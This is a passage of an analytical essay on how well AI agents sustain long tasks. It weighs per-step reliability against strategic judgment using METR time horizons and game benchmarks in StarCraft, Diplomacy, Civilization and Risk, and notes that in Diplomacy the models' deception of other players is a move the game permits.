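If we apply this to METR's figures and treat each minute of human work as one step, an agent needs to get 99.77% of steps right for a five-hour horizon and 99.97% for a forty-hour horizon. These two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Better reliability on each step could therefore, in principle, account for the whole rise from Opus 4.5's horizon to a work week, though this doesn't show that it did.

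Sinha and colleagues make a similar calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and also test execution separately from planning. They give the model a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall outside knowledge, so a wrong total can only come from faulty execution.

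Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This supports the point about compounding. But accuracy per turn also fell as the run continued, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Letting the model reason at length before answering largely removed this effect, but using a larger model did not.

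So one mistake can make the next more likely. An agent making repeated mistakes for this reason may seem to have lost sight of its goal when it is only copying the quality of the earlier work in its record. A cleaner record or more reasoning before each step would fix this, but a better strategy wouldn't help.

METR's data raise a different problem for the formula. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task of that length, six attempts would produce mixed results on about 97% of tasks. Random slips therefore can't be the main reason for its failures. Some tasks must have required something that GPT-5 consistently lacked, but the time horizon doesn't show whether that was knowledge,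 a particular technique or the ability to find the right approach.

### Noticing that an approach is wrong

An obvious objection to the formula is that people make mistakes all day and still finish their work, because they notice the mistakes and fix them. This is easy to add. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, only the rest do damage, and

$$H_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

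An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors can go about 693 steps, the same number as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Two agents with equal horizons may therefore work very differently, one working carefully and the other making and repairing many more errors.

The stronger version of the objection concerns mistakes in judgment rather than slips. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. Suppose a website is slow and an agent blames the database. It correctly codes ten database improvements, but the site is still slow because the cause is a network setting. Every step succeeded, so $p$ was 100%, but the agent failed because it never questioned its theory.

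Dropping the database theory takes some strategic judgment, because the agent doesn't know the right model of the system and has to give up a direction it has already put work into. I therefore expect METR's longer tasks to require some of this judgment, and an agent that completes week-long tasks can't just be very reliable at routine work.

But the feedback is much faster than in the shop. Within a minute of each fix, the agent can see that the site is still slow, while the shop agent had to wait until March for its evidence. It can test ten theories in an afternoon, so it doesn't need to be very good at guessing which one to try first.

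### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers an example of how much work toward a fixed goal can achieve. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

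The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in separate checks, which included compiling all 175,187 files and testing the proof with a second, independently written checker.

The formula for compounding errors implies that a proof this long would almost certainly fail if each step had even a tiny chance of being wrong and nobody checked it. The checker rejects faulty steps and lets the author try again, so $c$, as defined above, is close to 100% for errors of logic. But it can't determine whether a correct lemma (an intermediate result) will be useful, so someone still has to choose the overall approach.

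Alpöge seems to have done at least some of this. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. We can't tell who thought of what from the finished proof, written versions of which ran to more than 250,000 pages. A trace of the months of work would be better evidence.

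AI doesn't always need an expert to choose its approach. The Quanta account contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In those cases a person chose the problem and the AI worked out how to solve it. This is good evidence that AI can choose an approach when the goal is fixed and the result can be checked. It's weaker evidence that AI can choose a direction in business or politics, where a failed attempt wastes more than computing time and nobody can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that worked.

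People also have to state the goal correctly. Torres lists questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any AI-generated Lean proof, including whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of it. A shop owner who wants "a successful year" has no ready-made formal statement of that goal.

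### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. They accept that progress on easily verified tasks has been rapid. But they worry that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use such tasks, and so may provide little evidence about the rest of the work. In their own first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

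METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

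Training is a plausible cause of this gap, much as Barak and Edelman argued, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Companies also currently divide the work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that complete well-defined research tasks of a few days, while people still judge which ideas to pursue. But a gap that comes from training may shrink if developers find better ways to score open-ended work, so it isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

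The gap also differs from the one between tactical skill and strategic judgment. Scoring a philosophical argument is open-ended, but it takes about an hour and doesn't commit anyone to a course of action, so a model could do it badly and still be good at running a company. Conversely, a long strategy game such as Civilization ends with a winner that any program can identify, but a player may have to commit to a direction hundreds of moves before finding out whether it was right.

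## Strategy games played by a single system

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In January 2019, the AI laboratory DeepMind showed recordings of its system AlphaStar beating two professionals at StarCraft II, a computer game in which each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands an army in real time. AlphaStar won five games out of five against both Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, since AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent.

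Many players disagreed. The average obscured bursts in the middle of fights, when AlphaStar's rate rose above 1,000 actions a minute with hardly a wasted click, whereas a professional's count includes a lot of nervous repetition. DeepMind's limit allowed these bursts because it capped the rate at 600 a minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use most of those within a single second. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

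The dispute is hard to settle because unit control affects which strategy is best. In one game Komincz built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers, but AlphaStar kept building Stalkers. It attacked from several sides and pulled damaged Stalkers out of the fight just before they would have died. This control made Stalkers a sensible choice for AlphaStar, though they would have been a strategic mistake for a person.

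Komincz won a live game against a newer version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He kept harassing its base with a few units from a transport, and each time AlphaStar turned its army around to chase them off, which gave him time to build a stronger force. AlphaStar seems to have failed to change a response that wasn't working. But the new version had trained for only about a week, so it may simply have been a weaker player.

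DeepMind then tightened the limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a version that used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier cap. One action could still select units and give them an order, which takes a person several clicks. Playing anonymously online, this version reached the top league with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of players. So AlphaStar didn't need the extreme bursts to play at a very high level, though those bursts may still have decided some of the games against the professionals.

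However, the later result is weak evidence of judgment under deep uncertainty. The rules of StarCraft II are fixed, and DeepMind's AlphaStar agents had each played for up to 200 years' worth of game time by January 2019, so much of what was uncertain for a newcomer was ordinary risk for them. They also learned from people, first by imitating recorded human games and later through rewards for following the order in which human players constructed their buildings.

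OpenAI Five, a system for the five-against-five game Dota 2, lost two exhibition games to professionals in August 2018 and beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil in April 2019. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training. It had also given the system a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds, close to a person's, though the system still received the state of the game directly instead of looking at a screen. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and human-written scripts chose which items to buy. Buying items is one of the longer-range decisions in Dota 2, so people had settled part of the strategy before the game began.

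### Scoring several abilities at once

Win rates couldn't settle the argument about AlphaStar, and many designers of newer language-model benchmarks report several scores for each model. Some record different statistics from the same games, but one strength, such as fast responses, can raise all of them. Others alter the game and compare the results, which gives much better evidence of separate abilities, provided the alteration affects only one of them.

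*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now well out of date, on six games including StarCraft II, Civilization and Diplomacy. It scored each model on strategic planning, real-time decisions, social reasoning, teamwork and adaptive learning. In StarCraft II, it tested planning against an opponent that builds up slowly and real-time decisions against one that attacks early. In Diplomacy, though, the statistics for planning, social reasoning and teamwork all come from the same scenario.

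The labels are also debatable. The StarCraft II statistics for strategic planning include the total minerals and gas the model collected. Collecting resources is largely execution, and because the statistic is a running total, a long, indecisive game can score higher than a quick win. The statistics for real-time decision-making include actions per minute. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-70B on planning (55 against 51) and much lower on real-time decisions (40 against 66). This could mean that the models have different abilities, or only that one responded faster.

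Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tested the effect of time directly. Their benchmark, STAR, is a wargame on a small hexagonal map in which two models command equal armies. In the turn-based mode a model can think for as long as it likes, and in the real-time mode the game continues while it thinks. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Turn-based | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
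| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

The "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer, did better than their non-thinking counterparts in untimed games but worse in timed ones. The timed and untimed games had different sets of opponents, so the ranking within each pair is more informative than the percentages.

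Li and colleagues call this a "strategy–execution gap" and conclude that planning and execution are distinct abilities in language models. But they varied the time available for thinking, and they explain the results mostly by response speed, which depends partly on the computers running the model. They suggest that GLM-4.6 did well in real time because its provider had optimised its servers. A slow model may carry out its plans well but too late. Much of what they call strategy is also closer to tactical skill. Their examples of sophisticated behaviour include pulling back an injured archer, concentrating attacks on one enemy and fighting from the jungle.

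STAR has a second rating that is meant to capture how well a model won. It multiplies the winner's gain in Elo rating by

$$M = 1 + \alpha U + \beta T$$

Here $U$ is the share of the winner's units that survived, $T$ is the share of the maximum game time left over, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. If both weights are 0.5, a model that beat an equally rated opponent in half the time with half its army intact would earn 24 points instead of the usual 16. This rating comes from the same matches as the ordinary one, and in the turn-based mode the two ranked all 14 models in the same order. It also assumes that good strategists win quickly and keep their units alive, although sacrificing most of an army is sometimes the right decision.

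*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) removed the time pressure instead. It uses Beyond All Reason, a real-time strategy game whose software handles aiming, pathfinding and other fine control. The game pauses while the model thinks, and in full games the model gives orders about once per minute of game time, which rules out bursts of rapid actions like AlphaStar's.

The benchmark has five mini-games as well as full games. In these, the model has to meet production targets before a deadline, defend several buildings against staggered attacks, scout and destroy a fortified base, fight alongside an ally, or survive waves of enemies whose composition it knows in advance. The mini-game scores come from separate scenarios and rank models differently. At the middle difficulty level, Grok-4.6 won 83% of the production games and Gemini-3.7-Flash won 67%, but Grok-4.6 won only 13% of the defence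 games, compared with 60% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how much each mini-game required different abilities. The intended ability was rated highest, but the others were also present, and the researchers don't claim that any mini-game isolates one ability. Every mini-game also supplies a fixed goal, and the wave-based one reveals what the enemy will send. The mini-games therefore mostly help distinguish kinds of tactical skill and short-range planning from one another, and don't show whether a model can choose a direction for itself.

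The full games require more of that, and people did far better in them than models did. Using the same interface, people won all their duels at every difficulty level, while the best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, won 100%, 43% and 30% as the difficulty rose. In the hardest four-way games, people won seven out of ten and no model won any. The human results show that a player can win through the interface. However, the test covered eight models, including several small ones and no Claude models, so the best current systems may come closer to people.

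The harness made about as much difference as the model. Gemini-3.7-Flash won 17% of the easiest duels with one harness, 43% and 80% with two others, and 100% with the one Kim and colleagues built. Their harness lets the model command units in groups and prepare follow-up orders. Without these features, the model's win rate at the middle difficulty level fell from 43% to 7%. A reader who saw only the final scores could easily attribute to better strategy a gain that came from a better way of giving orders.

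### Negotiation and broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate, then issue their orders at the same time, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents AI Diplomacy, a version built for language models. The model under test plays France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Most of the paper's measures come from these games, including the final score, the share of invalid orders and how warmly the other players regard France.

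Duffy and colleagues also ran the games without negotiation. When players could negotiate, the two strongest models, o3 and Kimi-K2, scored about the same, with o3 ahead by 0.65 points ($p = 0.79$). Without negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points ($p = 0.021$). The researchers suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, o3's skill at diplomacy was holding back its military play, and the ordinary score didn't show it. The evidence is thin, because a significant lead in one condition and an insignificant one in the other don't establish that the lead changed.

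A separate analysis tracked whether four models kept their promises. Each model broke between 35% and 51% of its promises on average. The models most often broke promises to support another player's units (66% to 76%) and least often broke promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom.

Some of the apparent betrayals may instead have been errors by models that meant to help. Support orders are hard to write correctly, and these models often got them wrong. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders in the main test, and the analysis counted a failure to act as a broken promise. An evaluator could test this explanation by checking whether the model tried to issue the promised order.

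Duffy and colleagues also show how much strategy a prompt can supply. Small models tended to leave their units where they were, so the researchers wrote increasingly aggressive instructions, ending with "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59% to 24%, and Devstral-Small went from winning three games out of ten to winning nine. The instructions also gave Devstral-Small better examples of how to write orders, so its gain isn't all due to being told to attack. But the decision to attack came from the researchers, and readers can't tell that from the final score.

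Their software can also restart a game from a chosen moment and replay one phase up to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the text that whole games would require. This suits the study of tactical skill because every attempt starts from the same position. In one test, they made every other player Turkey's enemy and compared ways for Turkey to win them over. Lying worked better than appealing to fairness. But a single phase is too short to show whether winning those players over would still benefit Turkey twenty turns later.

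### Civilization VI

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson et al., 2026) tests whether an agent keeps track of the whole game at all. It uses Civilization VI, in which players build civilizations and can win in six ways, including by conquest, science, culture and diplomacy. An unrelated benchmark with the same name uses Civilization V, so the two are best called CivBench VI and CivBench V. The agent plays against the game's built-in opponents, and a game can last over 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls.

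The agent has 76 tools and sees only what it requests. One tool reports how close each player is to each kind of victory and gives a simple assessment of which routes look viable. Andrews and colleagues can therefore tell from the trace whether a piece of information was unavailable to an agent or the agent never asked for it.

Every agent also receives a playbook of more than 200 lines, which Andrews and colleagues refined over ten games. It explains that the agent receives only the information it requests, and recommends checking diplomacy, religion and progress towards all six kinds of victory every 20 turns. It sets targets for growth, such as four or five cities by turn 100. The agent must also keep a diary with a field for concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

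Andrews and colleagues ran the agents in April 2026, and 23 games met their standards for a complete run. The agents won three, all by science. The table gives the results by model, along with two figures taken from the traces:

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no check of victory progress in the last 20 turns | Follow-through within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
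| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | not measured |

The wins don't show that any of these models is better than another, since differences this large would often arise by chance ($p = 0.53$). The final scores don't show it either, because each model's scores varied about as much from game to game as the models differed from each other. Telling the models apart would take many more games, and each game costs between \$31 and \$229 and lasts two to eight hours. Newer models have since replaced all four.

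This is why Andrews and colleagues turned to the traces, for which they defined two measures. The *Proactive Monitoring Rate* is the share of an agent's tool calls that check the strategic situation:

$$\text{PMR} = \frac{\text{strategic monitoring calls}}{\text{all calls except routine ones such as ending a turn}}$$

The other measure has the name *Reflection–Action Gap*, or RAG@$K$, although a higher score means a smaller gap. It takes the commitments in an agent's diary, such as "Found second city", and scores how many the agent carried out within the next $K$ turns:

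$$\text{RAG@}K = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{N}$$

$Y$ is the number of commitments carried out, $P$ the number partly carried out and $N$ the total. If an agent commits to ten things, carries out five and partly carries out two, it scores 60%.

### How often the agents looked

Strategic monitoring made up between 0.96% and 2.13% of calls, depending on the model. Even a diligent player could have a low rate, because most calls in a long game concern individual units and cities. An agent that followed the playbook's schedule exactly would make three checks every 20 turns, or 45 in a 300-turn game. If the game took 4,000 calls, those checks would be 1.1% of the total.

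How often the agents checked progress towards victory is better evidence. The playbook recommended checking every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75. In all 20 defeats, the tool would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in 8 of them the agent didn't check during those last 20 turns.

The observed miss rate was 40%, about what sparse checking alone would produce. An agent that checks every 30 turns will miss a third of all 20-turn periods, and one that checks every 75 turns will miss nearly three-quarters. The agents don't seem to have checked less at the critical moment, but they also monitored no more towards the end of the game than before.

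In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check but still lost. It may have looked too late or been too weak to respond. Andrews and colleagues didn't test whether more monitoring would have won more games, and three victories are too few to tell by comparing them with the defeats. An experiment could settle this by giving some agents a summary of victory progress every 20 turns and leaving others to ask for it.

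People also have an advantage unrelated to judgment. A person playing Civilization VI sees the map, scores and various warnings on the screen without asking, while the agent has to make a call for each. Andrews and colleagues call this the *sensorium effect*. It makes comparing agents with ordinary human players unfair, but it doesn't fully excuse the agents, because the playbook listed what to check and when. And outside games, important information often doesn't appear automatically, so an agent has to know when to ask for it.

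### Neglect and changes of plan

Other researchers had already noticed a gap between what models know and what they do. *BALROG* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on several games, reports that models could explain strategies they didn't carry out. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, they knew that eating rotten food can kill the character, but often died from eating it. Sensible replanning doesn't explain this, since it is hard to imagine a good reason to eat rotten food.

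The Civilization VI results are harder to interpret. The follow-through scores cover 142 commitments from 13 of the 23 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and labelled the commitments, and it agreed with a human reader on 92 of 100 sampled. The agents fulfilled some commitments late, as the combined score rose from 41% after five turns to 58% after ten and 63% after twenty. But even after twenty turns, they had fulfilled nearly half of their commitments only in part or not at all.

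An agent can get a low follow-through score because it forgot its plan or because it found something better to do. For example, if an agent plans to found a city by a river and an enemy army arrives there three turns later, it would score higher by sending the settlers anyway than by turning them back. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest follow-through and the most wins, with two. Two wins are too few to support any broader conclusion, but they show that an agent can win with a low score.

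Another complication is that the agents wrote concrete plans in the diary because the playbook told them to, and they may have treated the planning field as a form to fill in. A person who has to list five intentions every morning will probably list some they don't much care about. Andrews and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the score as a measure of how well agents carry out plans they were prompted to make.

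In one game of Civilization VI, Claude Opus 4.6 spent about 50 turns on a nuclear plan to stop a rival from winning a cultural victory, but lost when the same rival won a diplomatic victory. Like the shop agent that filled its storeroom with DVD players, it kept working on one plan and overlooked the decisive evidence. If it had checked all six kinds of victory every 20 turns, it would have done so at least twice in that time.

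This looks like a failure of strategic judgment rather than of execution, since even a perfectly executed plan against the rival's culture might not have stopped its diplomacy. But the agent may have known about the diplomatic threat and been unable to stop both threats, in which case gambling on the nuclear plan could have been reasonable. The agent's trace would help distinguish these explanations if it showed whether the agent had asked about the rival's diplomatic progress and what it had concluded.

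The follow-through measure could even be misleading in such a case. An agent that completed every step of the nuclear plan on schedule would score close to 100%. An agent that noticed the diplomatic threat after 20 turns and abandoned the plan would score lower despite showing better judgment. To separate follow-through from judgment, an evaluator would have to assess whether each change of plan made sense given what the agent knew at the time.

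Andrews and colleagues regard both patterns as departures from instructions, not proof that the agents lacked an ability, which seems right. The traces are strong evidence that these agents checked on their rivals less often than the playbook recommended. They are weaker evidence of how well the agents would choose an overall strategy, because the playbook had already supplied much of the general approach and a single model did both the planning and the playing. CivBench V and a study of the board game Risk avoid the second problem by giving planning and execution to different systems.

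## Experiments that give planning and execution to different systems

To compare four managers, the shop's owner could open four identical shops and give each the same clerk, who does all the bargaining, selling and bookkeeping, so that the managers decide only what to sell. If one shop then earned far more than the others year after year, a better clerk couldn't be the reason.

Several researchers have tested AI by keeping the *executor*, the system that carries out decisions, the same for every contestant and changing only the *planner*, the system that sets direction. The idea predates language models. According to *Terra Nova* (2025), Amato and Shani built a Civilization IV player in 2010 that learned which of four general policies to follow, while a fixed program carried them out.

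The number-adding test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives every model the same plan and compares how well each one carries it out. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Two models that plan equally well could therefore get very different scores on a task that requires both planning and execution, so an evaluator who wants to measure planning has good reason to use the same executor for every model.

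### Language models as strategists in Civilization V

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as strategists in Civilization V. In its benchmark, CivBench V, the game's own AI directs every unit, whereas the agents that Andrews and colleagues tested in Civilization VI had to do this themselves.

After each turn, the model reads a report on its cities, armies, rivals and progress towards victory. It chooses which kind of victory to aim for (conquest, science, culture or diplomacy), the next technology to research and the next policy to adopt. It also sets 34 priorities, such as how much weight to give attacking, founding cities or earning gold. The game's AI then moves the units, runs the cities and fights the battles. This AI normally follows a rule-based strategist, which volunteers have improved for more than a decade. The model replaces only that strategist,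 so the same AI carries out the plans of both the model and a built-in opponent.

Most of the same researchers had already tried this arrangement with two models in four-player games. In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran 2,327 games and found no significant difference in win rate between either model and the built-in rules. GPT-OSS-120B won 2.65 percentage points less often than the rules ($p = 0.18$), so the true difference probably lies between about 6.5 points worse and 1.3 points better. It also spent 44 percentage points more of its time aiming for conquest. The planner therefore did change the course of the game, but the two very different strategies won about equally often.

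CivBench V has eight players in each game. Chen and colleagues ran 307 games with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

### Estimating who is winning

An eight-player game takes about a day of computer time and produces one winner, so wins alone would provide very little information. Chen and colleagues therefore trained statistical models to estimate each player's chance of victory on every turn. The model they chose uses how much of the game has passed and 23 facts about each player, such as population, technology and votes in the game's world congress.

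They checked the estimates in three ways. First, they measured accuracy. Given one random position from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser, the estimator rates the winner's position higher 86.5% of the time. The game's own score does so 82.5% of the time and is poor at predicting any victory except conquest. Second, they checked whether the estimates depend on sensible things, and the estimates mostly do. For example, in the simplest version, falling behind in technology considerably lowers a player's estimated chances. Third, they compared seven different estimators, which ranked the strategists similarly, with an average correlation of 0.925. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven learned from the same games and used much the same information.

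The estimator evaluates each turn separately, which could be a problem for measuring strategic judgment because it may miss a plan that is close to success but hasn't yet changed the visible facts. In 146 of 551 games, the winner wasn't the player with the strongest average position. Chen and colleagues correct for this by ranking the winner first, and the broad ranking of strategists is the same without the correction. But the correction helps only plans that succeed, so a player who was two turns from winning with a plan the estimator missed gets no credit for it if a rival wins first.

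### How the models compared with the rules

Chen and colleagues converted players' positions within games into Elo ratings. For comparison, they included a floor player whose strategy they had mostly suppressed. It leaves every priority at its default value and picks technologies and policies at random. Each model played in two setups, one with the full report each turn and one in which a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised the details of cities, armies and events. These are some of the ratings:

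| Strategist | Full report | Summarised briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| Built-in rules | 1500 | not applicable |
| Floor player | 1339 | not applicable |

The gap of 161 points between the rules and the floor player corresponds to an expected share of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-161/400}} \approx 0.72$$

The rules should therefore finish ahead of the floor player in about 72% of the games they share. This is not their chance of winning, since they also compete against six other players.

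The floor player makes the other results easier to interpret. If it had matched the rules, the choice of direction would have made no difference in this game, and the benchmark couldn't have measured how well a player chooses. But a player with almost no strategy still finishes ahead 28% of the time, so the executor and luck account for a good deal of the outcome.

The best setup, Kimi-K2.5 with briefings, was not significantly better than the rules ($p = 0.69$). Three other setups also came close to the rules, and every model beat the floor player. This is a respectable result for models with minimal instructions against a system that experts had tuned for years. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so we can't tell from this result whether the best current systems would only match the rules.

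The briefings raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen-3.5's by 75, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99. Sonnet 4.5 went from leading Kimi-K2.5 by 61 points with full reports to trailing it by 105 with briefings. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 could make good use of details that the weaker model left out, though the researchers didn't test this. Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games in each setup, while some other models' ratings took 50 or 60 games to settle. Still, these effects are large compared with the 161 points between the rules and the floor. Keeping the executor fixed therefore doesn't isolate the model's judgment, because the harness around the planner also affects the ratings.

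### Changing direction when already losing

Most models changed the kind of victory they were aiming for between two and six times a game, while the rule-based system changed it about 19.6 times. These models usually switched when they were already losing, with an estimated chance of winning well below the average player's one in eight.

The models may have waited too long to change plans, like the shop agent that reconsiders DVD players only after the storeroom is full. But a player who is winning has little reason to change, so even a good strategist would make many changes from a weak position. More frequent changes aren't necessarily better, since the best model setups performed as well as the rules while making far fewer. To test whether the models waited too long, an evaluator could reload saved games from the point where a plan began to fail and compare the results of switching and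 continuing. CivBench V suggests replaying saved games to compare how models respond to the same situation.

The models' choice of which victory to pursue gives clearer evidence of poor judgment. Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory with full reports and 78% with briefings. Both versions usually played in the same game, so they were competing for the same victory and reducing each other's chances. MiniMax-M2.5 mostly pursued culture when it had full reports, but earned its highest rating in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. However, it played only 15 of those games, and it may have chosen diplomacy because it was already doing well there.

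Some apparent mistakes may come from how the controls are named. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues noticed that models losing a war sometimes selected a strategy named "WinningWars". This strategy makes the executor attack more aggressively, which hastened their defeat. Chen and colleagues describe the choice as wishful thinking, but a model might have taken the name to mean the goal, and winning the war is a sensible goal for the losing side.

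The priorities are similarly obscure. A model can set its attacking priority to 75 without knowing how the game will use that number. It also can't declare war or sign a treaty directly. It can only adjust how readily the executor does so, and it may end up at war before it is ready. The rules have an advantage because the game's designers built these controls for them. The ratings therefore measure both strategic judgment and skill with unfamiliar controls, and may understate the judgment of models that use the controls badly. The difficulty isn't entirely artificial, since human leaders also have to work through people they can't fully control.

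### Risk with separate and shared executors

In the board game Risk, players place troops and attack neighbouring territories. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) used the game to compare models from four companies, first as complete players and then only as planners. The first player to control 65% of the territories won. On each turn, a player had 90 seconds to plan and another 90 to carry out its attacks.

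In the first tournament, each model planned and executed its own turns. In the second, the models only planned, and a cheap, fast model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried out every plan. Each tournament had 32 games:

| Model | Wins as a complete player | Wins as a planner only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 (complete) or GPT-5.5 (planner) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

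Four equally strong players would almost never produce results as uneven as those of the first tournament ($p \approx 0.000015$), but would often produce results as uneven as those of the second ($p \approx 0.82$). Ekne concludes that much of the original gap came from how the complete systems behaved, and that the models differed much less in planning.

Ekne also examined traces of 946 turns from the first tournament for signs of why Gemini had won. The final goal appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's plans and in no more than 3.1% of any other model's. It appeared more often as Gemini got closer to winning, and in every plan once Gemini held 20 territories. Gemini was also better at turning attacks into long chains of conquests, taking six or more territories on 38.7% of its turns, compared with 28.9% for Claude, 26.7% for Kimi and 23.4% for GPT-5.1.

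Turns whose plans mentioned the goal gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. This is weak evidence about whether keeping the goal in mind helps, because Gemini wrote nearly all the plans that mentioned it, so the comparison is mostly between Gemini and the other players.

The second tournament is better evidence on this point. If Gemini had won because its plans stayed directed at the goal, those plans should have helped when Flash carried them out, but they won only a quarter of the games. This makes it more likely that Gemini won through its conquest chains, which are largely tactical skill and execution. However, Flash may have kept working toward the goal whichever model wrote the plan, which would have removed Gemini's advantage. The traces from the second tournament could show whether it did.

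### Were the planners really equal?

The second tournament's 32 games were too few to tell whether the planners were equally good or one was twice as likely to win as each of the others. Claude's ten wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 18% to 49%. If one planner's true win rate were 40% and the other three's were 20% each, a standard test on 32 games would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

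A limited executor can hide real differences between planners. Suppose one planner finds a chain of six attacks that would win the game and another finds only the first three. If the executor runs out of time after three attacks, both planners get the same result.

A smaller test by Ekne suggests that Flash wasn't an especially bad executor. Of 15 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won eight with Flash carrying out its plans and four carrying them out itself. Flash won the other three using its own plans. Flash's speed may have helped under the 90-second limit, though the gap between eight wins and four could easily be luck. This was the only test that changed the executor while keeping the planner the same, and it did so for only one planner. Nobody repeated the four-way comparison with a different executor.

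The OpenAI model also changed between tournaments. GPT-5.1 played in the first and GPT-5.5 planned in the second, so the increase from six wins to eight can't be due to the shared executor alone. We can't assume GPT-5.5 was better, because in a separate set of games GPT-5.1 had beaten newer OpenAI models when it did both the planning and the execution.

The best-supported finding is that Gemini lost its lead, falling from 20 wins to 8. A drop that large would happen by chance about 1 time in 200, though one of its opponents had also changed. So Gemini's success in the first tournament probably depended heavily on carrying out its own plans. But this doesn't show that models barely differ in planning ability.

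A deliberately bad planner, like the floor player in CivBench V, would have made the result much more informative. If random plans had also won eight of 32 games, the test would have measured little except Flash. If they had won none, the four models' similar results would mean more.

### Planners that suit one executor better than another

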